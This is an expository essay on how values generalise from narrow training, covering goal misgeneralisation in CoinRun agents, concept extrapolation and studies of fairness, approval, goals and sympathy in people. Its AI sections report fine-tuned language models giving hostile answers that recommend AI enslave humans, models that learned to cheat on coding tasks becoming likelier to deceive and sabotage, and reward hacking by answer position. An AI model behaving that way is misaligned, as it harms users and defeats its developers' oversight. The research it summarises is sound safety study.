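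Children seem to take account of who chose the examples. In 2007, Fei Xu and Tenenbaum taught preschool children new names for unfamiliar objects. When a teacher picked three very similar objects and gave them the same name, children mostly kept the name for that narrow kind, but they extended it more widely when they had picked the similar objects themselves. The study only tested how children learn names. It is less clear that who chose the examples affects an evaluator behind fear or shame, and it makes no difference to the simple learning rule.

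### Fear that spreads across a category

Experiments on fear show that learned reactions can follow a concept, not just visual resemblance. In 2012, Joseph Dunsmoor, Alex Martin and Kevin LaBar showed people photographs of animals and tools. For some participants, animals sometimes came with an electric shock and tools never did; for others, it was the reverse. Each photograph showed a different animal or tool, so nobody could learn which particular picture was dangerous. People still came to expect shocks from the dangerous category, and their skin conductance rose when they saw new members of it.

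The variety of the pictures probably helped. If every shock had come with a spaniel, "spaniels", "dogs" and "animals" would all have fitted, and the size principle would have favoured "spaniels", the narrowest. When the shocks come with a spaniel, a lizard and a goose, few concepts narrower than "animals" cover all three.

How far fear spreads also depends on which members of the category are paired with shocks. In 2014, Dunsmoor and Gregory Murphy found that fear learned from typical members of a category spread to atypical members more readily than the other way round. Fear of sparrows, for example, would be more likely to spread to penguins than fear of penguins would be to spread to sparrows. Shepard's law alone can't explain the asymmetry, because the distance between a sparrow and a penguin is the same in both directions. Perhaps people who learn from penguins infer a narrower concept,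 such as flightless birds, while people who learn from sparrows infer birds in general.

The participants already had these categories, and a series of animals and tools makes the intended distinction obvious. A child who doesn't yet have a firm concept of hurting can't attach fear to it as neatly. Still, these studies show that the world model's existing categories help determine which other things a reaction spreads to.

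### The agent that ignored the coin

The same ambiguity causes *goal misgeneralisation* in AI, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" both fitted every reward.

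When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout, so the failure didn't come from rewarding the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain one way a model can acquire goals its developers didn't intend.

The agent was an actor-critic system, and its two parts had learned different things from the same labels, both of them wrong. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the wall there seemed to affect those values most. So Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could walk through that wall. If the actor had shared the critic's apparent goal, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it kept going right all 114 times it got there.

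In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, which required keys. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. People who hoard money they will never spend may have learned something similar.

A competent agent may still have learned the wrong goal, because an accurate world model is compatible with every goal that fits its training. An agent that performs well across many changes to its environment must have learned how the environment works, but the proof of this takes the agent's goal as given. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

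### Finding the cases that tell concepts apart

In CoinRun, this problem is easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents found coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth.

This works if the designers already know which two concepts they need to separate. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a method that doesn't require this knowledge. In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 level in 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 percent of the possible reward. Training that stops within 1 percent of the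 best result may therefore leave it running to the corner.

Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A second program searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on exactly the levels where the cheese has moved, so the program selects those levels more and more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent that came close to minimising its worst regret would perform almost as well as possible on any mix of levels from the same game.

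Their experimental results are somewhat weaker than the proof. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent, and the best succeeded at 1 level in 100,000. But that method used the exact best possible score, which is rarely available outside a toy game. A version that estimated the best score from the agent's own past results did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The method also needs a reliable reward in the unusual levels, so it would not help the girl's mother with the blows she never sees.

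The agent could instead ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent call on a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. However, when the decision to ask relied on the agent's internal state, it asked only after making mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. If so, moving the coin wouldn't have made it unsure, and the failure lies partly in its world model, because an evaluator can't attach value to a concept that its inputs don't contain.

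### Salient features and early lessons

When the labels fit several concepts, something in the learner determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, usually choosing the object that matched the colour of its training goal over the one that matched the shape.

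Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black diamond in a maze. Most agents trained on one object and then on a second. Each agent then faced mazes containing two objects, in 276 pairings, many of which included colours and shapes it had never seen. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, but their choices were largely predictable. When the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often in about 90 percent of new pairs.

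In these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the earlier result. Networks apparently have no general preference between the two, and which one they favour depends on the details of the images and the network. Salience matters, perhaps because the learning rule gives a larger share of the update to inputs that are more strongly active when the label arrives.

The order of training mattered too. After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even those the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, it gained value, and the new feature alongside it gained much less than it would have alone. Psychologists call this *blocking*, and the learning rule produces it. If the girl has already learned that hurting people is worth −9, a scolding for hitting her brother is exactly as bad as she expected, so the error is 0 and "hitting"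 gains no value of its own.

What an evaluator learns early may therefore determine what it learns from later labels. Brown and Young built a simple model of this process with a few variables per agent. It predicted the agents' preferences well from their training history, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. This is encouraging for forecasting agents' values, although these agents valued only coloured shapes.

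### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can err in the other direction by generalizing too broadly from a narrow set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, some of them recommending that AI enslave humans. The team's 2026 article in *Nature* reported the effect in several leading models.

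The examples fit "write insecure code", but they also fit "harm the person you are talking to". A control experiment supports this reading. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the second concept fit poorly, and the model didn't become hostile elsewhere even though the code was equally insecure.

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive and sabotage, but much less so if their instructions during training had described the cheating as acceptable. Also in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. It then sometimes responded as though it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the telegraph as a major recent invention.

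By the size principle, thousands of examples that all involve code should overwhelmingly favour a concept restricted to code. But networks learn by adjusting what they already have rather than by applying that principle directly, and a broad change can be easier to make than a narrow one. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found evidence for this in models trained on bad medical advice. They could confine the damage to medicine only by penalising any change in the model's answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the damage spread.

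An evaluator doesn't always learn the broader concept that fits its labels. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), language models were rewarded for correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but in the biased training set the correct answer was option A. Although the reward was accurate, the models learned to choose by position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the shift, though unevenly. A later section covers the related case of reward models that agree on their training data but disagree elsewhere.

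### Values that refer to a world model

One ambiguity remains no matter how varied the examples are. The reader wants the defendant to be free, and not merely to believe that he is. If he died in prison and the news never reached her, the outcome would still be bad by her own standards. She values his freedom, which she represents in her world model but never observes directly. All her evidence about him comes through observations, so any label that fits "he is free" also fits "the news reports that he is free".

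John Wentworth named this the *pointers problem* in 2020. Human values are about things in people's world models. To serve those values, an AI would have to find what corresponds to those things in the world or in its own, quite different world model. Sometimes nothing corresponds to them. For example, a man who wants his grandmother's ghost to be at peace has a real value even though the ghost may not exist.

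In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford before co-founding Aligned AI, considers an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The concept that fits its labels best is "videos of happy people", and the AI might fill the universe with them. Armstrong thinks "people out in the world who are happy" comes close behind, because an AI with a good world model could fit the videos to human happiness far more easily than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If he is right, someone only has to rule out the first concept. He says he strongly believes this but hasn't proved it.

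Brains may have a partial solution, because the visceral predictors in Byrnes's account respond to what a person believes is there as well as what she sees, though her belief may be false.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's proposed remedy is *concept extrapolation*. When features that used to occur together no longer do, the AI should notice, list the concepts its old labels could have meant, and then choose carefully among them or ask. In his simplest example, every training picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it, and every picture of an unsmiling person has the word "sad". If the AI later sees pictures of unsmiling people with "happy" written on them, it should produce two candidates for what its reward was about, the face and the text.

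It is less obvious how the AI would know that its labels fit two concepts. Armstrong describes a task in which a picture of a 0 above a 0 has the label "zero", and a picture of a 1 above a 1 has the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the pictures by the upper left curve of either 0, or by any of hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong's answer is to use unlabelled pictures to narrow the choice. If many new pictures show a 0 above a 1, the AI can infer that the digits vary separately while the parts of each digit stay together. It can therefore learn which concepts are the plausible candidates without new labels, and needs a label only to choose between them.

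In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the game. Their agent trained with the coin on the right, then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared the new scenes with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the one for reaching the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with that function as its reward.

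| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

A single choice by a person helped a good deal, and even the agent that hedged between the candidates improved. The comparison with the standard agent is not quite fair, though, because that agent did not get to practise in the new levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to check how it arrived at just two candidates. If the concept were "justice" instead of a coin, there might be dozens of candidates, and no picture would distinguish them.

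Armstrong accepts that a concept may have several reasonable successors, or none. He counts the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success. Most people today would agree, but they judge that path by the values it led to, and many of the declaration's signers would have called it a mistake. Section 10 returns to concepts that break as understanding grows.

### Inferring one value from another

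In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) distinguishes underdetermination from the *value generalisation problem*. Underdetermination occurs when the same behaviour fits several explanations. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Knowing that Ben hates anchovies helps to resolve this. The value generalisation problem would remain even if an AI interpreted everything Ben did correctly, because it would see him react to only a fraction of the things he cares about and would have to predict the rest.

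He argues that people solve it routinely. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. Many values depend on others in this way, so the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

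When $x$ either happens or doesn't, his simplest version of the impact reduces to

$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = \big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big]\,\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big]$$

In an invented example, having flu is worth −100 to someone and not having it is worth 0. She believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, so its impact is −100 × (0.02 − 0.10) = 8. If the injection itself is worth −1, being vaccinated is worth 7 to her, even if she had never thought about vaccines before.

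This is a good account of how values extend to unfamiliar outcomes, including catastrophes that have never happened. But it needs the basic values to be right, and the girl's three lessons differ in their basic values. If $r$ attaches to being seen, a correct application of the formula will make a locked door valuable. De Font-Reaulx supports the account with evidence that the brain computes expected values on a common scale, which is more contested than he allows. He also leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a mistake, such as a smoker's belief that smoking is harmless.

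### Armstrong's 2026 programme and its critics

In 2026, Armstrong began looking for people and money for a research programme on value generalisation, possibly as a company. It has three steps:

1. The AI recognises that a situation is unlike its training in a way that matters to its values, and stops.
2. It works out which concepts and values apply, so that it can ask a person a useful question.
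3. It weighs those concepts and reaches a decision, with less and less human help as it improves.

He thinks the task is harder than generalising about facts. A scientist can discard a concept that stops being useful, as chemists discarded vitalism, but an AI that is supposed to prevent human suffering can't discard "human" or "suffering" because they are unnecessary in physics. No experiment would reveal the right extension, either.

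Armstrong believes that current language models handle the third step well and the first two badly. His example adapts the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. Armstrong told the model Claude Fable 5 about a naturalist who defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener seizes "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model defended the fellow's humanity. It recognised the similarity to Plato's story and remarked that a plucked bird would have made a better counterexample, but it never considered that the fellow might be one.

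One reader objected that the spectators in the story could see a chicken, while the model had only a few misleading words. The objection seems fair, since "fellow" nearly always means a person, and Armstrong admits that he meant the wording to mislead. He replied that developers could fix this failure, or any other that someone points out, but the next unfamiliar situation would expose a new one. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test, because he can attribute each success to a patch. He concedes that both sides can read the evidence as confirming their own view.

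Another critic argued that language models learn from so much human writing that they pick up both human values and the human way of extending them to new cases. On this view, models start out about as good as people at extending values, and later training can damage that ability. The insecure-code experiments fit this fairly well, since the original model behaved decently on the same questions before it was trained on a narrow set of examples.

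*Building AIs that do human like philosophy* argues that sufficiently advanced AIs will probably become able to extend human concepts well by default, so the greater concern is whether they will be disposed to act on the result. Armstrong agrees that knowing what people would want is different from pursuing it, which is why he wants to build the extension of values into an AI's goals from the start. But training has to instil that disposition as well, and the labels for it are ambiguous too. An AI rewarded whenever its trainers approve of how it extended a value could learn to extend values well or to win its trainers' approval.

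## How do justice, careers and distant people come to matter?

The girl whose mother scolded her could have learned merely to avoid being seen. But as an adult she minds an unjust verdict against a stranger abroad, so something must have favoured a broader concept as she grew up. She has also spent much of her adult life working towards a career, though innate circuits detect neither careers nor verdicts. Justice, careers and distant people seem to gain value in partly different ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

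### Refusing an unfair share

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. In each pair, one child decided whether to accept or reject an experimenter's division of food treats. If she rejected it, neither child got any. About half of the deciders faced divisions that gave them one treat and the other child four, while the rest faced the reverse. All deciders also faced equal divisions of one treat each. Deciders showed an aversion to inequality if they rejected unequal divisions more often than equal ones.

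In all seven societies studied, children came to reject getting less than another child, by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in Mexico. Children came to reject getting more in just three societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they began several years later.

A child who turns down the smaller share gives up one treat to deprive someone else of four. This could be an early sense of fairness, or spite and a wish not to fall behind a rival. Either way, she is the one offered less, so her own anger can act as the label. Turning down the larger share is harder to explain, because she gives up four treats and the other child loses only one. It is also closer to the reader's concern about the verdict, since in both cases someone else is the victim.

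Blake and colleagues suggest that this second kind of fairness depends more on culture. Societies with more trade between strangers tend to have stronger norms of equal division, which children may absorb. Western parents also encourage independence, which may make children worry earlier about their reputation. The Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, but nobody tested whether that mattered. People in the four other societies may still acquire this kind of fairness after childhood.

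Children can know a fairness rule well before they follow it. In a 2013 study by Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris, children as young as three said that they ought to share stickers equally, but only those aged about seven or eight did so. The younger children's world models already contained the rule, but they did not yet value following it more than keeping the stickers.

Reputation matters to older children. Alex Shaw and colleagues reported in 2014 that most 6- to 8-year-olds divided things fairly when an experimenter would know what they had done, but fewer did so when they could take the better prize and still appear fair. Some who stayed fair may have cared about fairness itself or imagined someone finding out.

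### An innate pleasure in approval

Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* that people innately enjoy being thought well of. He attributes this to the same hypothetical circuit that makes a friend's happiness pleasant, an effect he calls Sympathy Reward. The circuit produces Approval Reward when the friend feels good about us, and a negative reward when the friend disapproves of us.

Approval Reward would make people follow the norms of people they like or admire, but not other people's norms. For example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. People who rebel against prevailing norms have usually taken their own norms from someone else, perhaps a film character or a historical figure.

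A person can get a little approval by imagining how she would look to someone she admires, much as the simulated agent went on rewarding itself after its caregiver left. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks this habit produces what people sometimes call pride. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, quoted in an article by Estrada for the University of California, Santa Barbara, likewise describes pride as "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that others value.

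The habit could keep someone honest when nobody is watching. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and staying anxious despite knowing the spider can't get out. But he expects the effect to be weak in some cases, and he is more confident that it works in the short term than that it lasts.

One of Byrnes's readers objected that Approval Reward can't explain how people started punishing each other for breaking norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that the pattern could begin without any norms. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Alice gets angry because Beth is making her evening worse. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. If Carol admires Doris, who loves honesty, Carol can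 then get angry at a liar to show that she loves honesty too. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes hasn't worked out how the brain reclassifies Beth as an enemy.

The theory's greater weakness as an explanation of justice is that people can approve of anything. Byrnes's examples of what a person's idols might admire include honesty, ruthlessness and baggy jeans. Approval Reward could explain why the reader wants to be the sort of person who objects to unfair trials, but not why so many groups admire fairness. Another reader described herself as having almost no concern for others' suffering but being extremely sensitive to what they think of her, which is hard to explain if one circuit produces both rewards. Byrnes suggested that she might have guilt she doesn't notice, or might have learned long ago to shut out sympathy because it was so painful. Either is possible, but a theory that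 allows such explanations is hard to test.

### Norms, culture and reasons

Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms for learning the local rules, complying with them and punishing people who don't. On this view, people can follow an internalised norm as an end in itself, without any reward from approval. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that such mechanisms are genetically inherited. She thinks people comply with and enforce norms partly through general learning processes that other species share. In her view, children build the more explicit part, including talk about what is forbidden or required, through reasoning and social interaction.

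These views make different predictions about a person who doesn't care what anyone thinks of her. If norms get their force from approval, we would expect her to break them whenever it suits her, but if following norms is a basic motive, she could still be scrupulous.

Children's judgements about harm suggest that approval is not the only source of labels. In 1981, Judith Smetana found that preschool children considered hitting wrong even if their school had no rule against it, but were more likely to think that the wrongness of offences such as sitting in the wrong place depended on the rules. The simplest explanation is that the victim's distress provides its own label. The distinction between harm and rule-breaking is less clear in adults. In a 2007 study by Daniel Kelly and colleagues, adults were much more willing to excuse the whipping of a sailor if it happened 300 years ago, when it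 was customary.

Reasoning can then extend a value to cases where nobody is visibly distressed. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives an example from property law. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala interprets the change as allowing air travel while taking away little that landowners cared about. To see this, people had to know why they valued control of their land, and a list of their preferences would not have included the reasons.

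Byrnes gives reasoning a smaller role in *Social drives 1*. He describes moral reasoning as thinking thoughts and noticing that some seem good and others bad, largely because of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Both descriptions could be right. Reasoning can show the reader that a secret trial resembles a rigged game, but she may still need an evaluator that already dislikes rigged games. The source of that evaluator's labels is the least settled part, because its early training mixes her own losses, her brother's tears and her mother's approval.

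### Working towards a career

A student who wants to be a lawyer may study for years before she earns anything from it. Far too many lives are open to her to compare them all by adding up their future rewards. Juechems and Summerfield propose in *Where does value come from?* that she first picks a goal, and that getting closer to it is then rewarding in itself.

Their model comes from theories of hunger and thirst. The body has a desired level of water, and a drink is rewarding because it reduces the gap between the current level and the desired one. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn further desired levels for things like professional status, financial stability and moral worth. If $\theta_i$ is a person's current position on one of these dimensions and $\theta_i^*$ is the desired one, her overall distance from her goals is

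$$\delta = \Big(\sum_i |\theta_i^* - \theta_i|^k\Big)^{1/k}$$

and the reward for an action is the reduction in $\delta$. The number $k$ determines how much the largest gap dominates.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and the student is 3 steps short of the career she wants and 4 steps short of the friendships she wants. Her distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Three steps towards the career reduce it to 4, for a reward of 1. Three steps towards the friendships reduce it to √(9 + 1), about 3.2, for a reward of about 1.8. The same effort earns more reward where she is further behind, which would explain why a person can work hard for a promotion and then find that she mostly wants to see her friends.

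The arithmetic also shows a gap in the theory. If the student stopped wanting to be a lawyer, her distance would fall from 5 to 4, just as if she had become one. But giving up usually feels like disappointment, so the brain must treat changing a goal differently from making progress towards it. People are reluctant to change their goals. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, argues that this stubbornness is useful because it saves mental effort, protects a goal from distractions and keeps people motivated when no tangible reward is near.

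Juechems and Summerfield support their proposal with an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The payoff depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance, and activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate tracked the size of the imbalance. But the zoo's success was worth money, so participants had an ordinary reason to care about it. The researchers also cite a 1997 study in which New York taxi drivers seemed to go home once they had earned a target amount, even on busy days. That example is now doubtful, because Henry Farber's 2015 analysis of trip records from 2009 to 2013 found that drivers mostly worked longer when pay was better.

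### Images that become rewards

More direct evidence comes from experiments that turn a meaningless picture into a goal. McDougle and colleagues (2022) found in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* that people could learn which actions to take when the only feedback was an abstract image they had just been told to aim for. The images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, as points did. These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active as people took in the goal.

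In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins repeated the behavioural part with a different task. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. A correct answer produced "+1" in some blocks and a fractal image labelled beforehand as the goal in others.

| Feedback | Correct answers when the goal image changed every trial | Correct answers when it stayed the same |
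|---|---|---|
| Points | 79% | 79% |
| Goal image | 65% | 76% |

Guessing would give 33 percent, so the images worked well. Points worked better, even when the image never changed, and people also said getting a point felt more rewarding.

Goals seem to work best when people can easily tell whether they have reached them. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) found that learning got worse as the number of different goal images in a block rose from one to four. In a second experiment, every block had the same number of goal images, but in some blocks a single feature, such as a solid fill, identified them all, while in others people had to consider shape, colour and fill together. People learned better with the single-feature rule, although nobody had told them to look for one. Molinaro and Collins think people first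 hold a goal in working memory, then compress it into a rule they can apply automatically.

If careers work this way, "pass the bar exam" should be a better source of reward than "be a good lawyer", which has no single feature to check. Some people may therefore pursue the qualification long after they forget what it was for.

The experiments are far from explaining how people come to value a career. Participants got the goal from an experimenter, kept it for minutes, and presumably already wanted to do well in the task. An image that means "you got it right" may get its value from that wish, just as a banknote gets its value from what it buys.

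Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people set their goals. They can't appeal to future reward, because in their theory reward depends on having a goal. They suggest that more complex goals arise as means of meeting simple needs, and that friends and advertising influence which goals people choose. Approval Reward would partly explain this choice. Byrnes thinks that the desires people regard as truly their own are disproportionately those their friends and idols admire. A woman who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will call the one her friends respect her passion and the other a weakness, and will direct her willpower accordingly.

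Byrnes disagrees with Juechems and Summerfield about why a goal persists. He thinks a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting rewards that innate circuits produce, so a law student whose circle lost all respect for lawyers should eventually lose interest, unless the work satisfied some other drive. In Juechems and Summerfield's account, the goal itself is enough to motivate her for as long as she holds it. Following people who pursue unfashionable goals in private would help to test these accounts against each other, though Byrnes could always argue that such people are motivated by imagining someone who admires them.

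### Hume's correction and Smith's earthquake

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume described sympathy as a process in which the idea of another person's feeling becomes lively enough to turn into the feeling itself. Sympathy weakens with distance, so people feel more of it for friends than for strangers, and more for compatriots than for foreigners. Yet they praise the same virtues in China as in England. Hume thought they correct for their position by judging character from a general point of view, much as they know that a distant object is larger than it looks. A diligent servant may inspire more affection than Brutus does in a history book, but people don't conclude that the servant is more admirable. Hume added that their feelings don't always change to match the corrected judgment.

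In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith imagined an earthquake that swallowed up China. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps consider the effects on trade, and then go about his business. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he wouldn't sleep. But he would be horrified to sacrifice a hundred million people to save the finger. Smith asked how such selfish feelings could go with such decent choices. His answer was conscience, an imagined impartial spectator who reminds the man that he is only one person among many and would deserve others' hatred if he made that trade. Smith didn't think benevolence was strong enough to explain the choice.

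Smith's case closely resembles Byrnes's thought experiment about the aliens and the bubble tea, but Byrnes refuses to press the button because the aliens' fate displeases him, whereas Smith's man refuses chiefly because of how he would appear to a fair judge. Smith's explanation is closer to Approval Reward. An important difference is that Smith held that people want to deserve praise as well as get it, so the judge's verdict can go against everything their friends admire.

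### One child or many

If sympathy depends on something like a face, a single named victim should attract more help than a statistic. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in 2007 with people who had just earned $5 for filling in surveys. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38 to a charity, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of Rokia's story.

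This famous result has not held up well. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification accounted for about 0.25 percent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was larger for a photograph of a single poor child. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman then repeated the key parts of the Rokia study with 1,004 Americans and found no effect.

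Pictures can still have large effects outside the laboratory. In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned on his way to Europe. Slovic and colleagues reported that donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose more than fiftyfold over the next week, though the death toll in Syria had been in the news for years. The surge had mostly faded within about six weeks. The photograph also brought enormous publicity, so the face may not explain the whole increase.

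The evidence that concern fails to grow with numbers is stronger, at least for donations. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Richard Carson's 1997 review pointed out that in most such surveys people will pay more for more, though the increase is often much less than proportional. Maier, Lucius Caviola and colleagues later ran four studies with 2,045 people, in which they tried to make donors think about numbers by asking first about one person and then about larger groups. This raised donations, but people still didn't offer more when the final group was larger. In a fifth study, which asked people to value a benefit instead of making a donation, the numbers did affect the answers.

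People can take numbers into account, but whether they do depends partly on the type of question. Someone deciding what to donate may ask herself how much she can afford or how sad the story is, and neither answer depends on whether there are 2,000 victims or 200,000. Byrnes's proposed circuit also has no mechanism for counting victims.

### Who gets sympathy

*Social drives 1* lists several ways an observer can fail to sympathize with someone who is suffering. The observer may not think about the victim at all, or may not think of her as a person, for instance by concentrating on a deformity. The observer may also see the victim as an enemy or as unimportant, or believe that she is doing fine. Observers have a motive to respond in these ways, because sympathy for someone in pain is unpleasant and each response brings relief. For example, someone upset by a news story about a defendant can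 close the page or decide that the defendant was probably guilty of something.

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking at suffering. He thinks they do so partly because they enjoy imagining themselves as visibly compassionate, and partly because anxiety can hold their attention against their will. The first motive may do little for strangers abroad, because we learn who is kind by watching how people treat someone in front of them. If a woman has never met the victim, her failure to help reveals nothing about her kindness. But once she has read a report about the victim and talked about it, her friends can judge her by whether she helps.

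People can also feel sympathy for things that don't need it. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help in 2022 because he believed it was sentient. Whether sympathy for LaMDA is a mistake depends on which things can suffer, as Byrnes acknowledges in the case of insects. A circuit that starts from faces could easily err by producing sympathy for a teddy bear and none for a prisoner known only through a statistic.

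People differ in how widely they draw their *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests they consider. In a 2019 study, Adam Waytz and colleagues asked Americans to divide 100 units of moral concern among 16 groups, from their immediate family to everything in existence. Liberals gave relatively more to the outer groups and conservatives to the inner ones. The fixed total forced a trade-off that real concern may not involve, and participants gave up nothing of their own by allocating units on a page. Still, political differences are hard to explain by a face detector that everyone shares. They suggest that categories such as "fellow citizen" and "human being" also acquire value, as "animal" did in the experiments on fear.

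Matti Wilks and colleagues reported in 2021 that most adults would save one person over many dogs, while children aged five to nine often chose the dogs. This difference also suggests that adults have learned to rank people above dogs, or at least that they are supposed to.

### Which values come loose from their cues

Sympathy seems to depend most on concrete cues. People feel it for someone they can picture, it fades as the mental picture fades, and it barely differs between a village and a province. A self-set goal can be as abstract as a fractal image that meant nothing a minute earlier, but it helps if success is easy to recognise. Approval can make almost anything matter to a person, including a style of jeans, as long as they can imagine an audience that cares.

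Justice draws on all of these, which may be why people apply it so unevenly. A child can see that four treats for one person and one for another is unequal, and can check it with a simple rule. When an innocent man is convicted, people can picture the victim and identify a rule that someone broke. A sentencing law that adds six months to 100,000 prison terms may do far more harm, but people have no obvious victim to picture, and they need statistics and argument to work out whether the law is fair.

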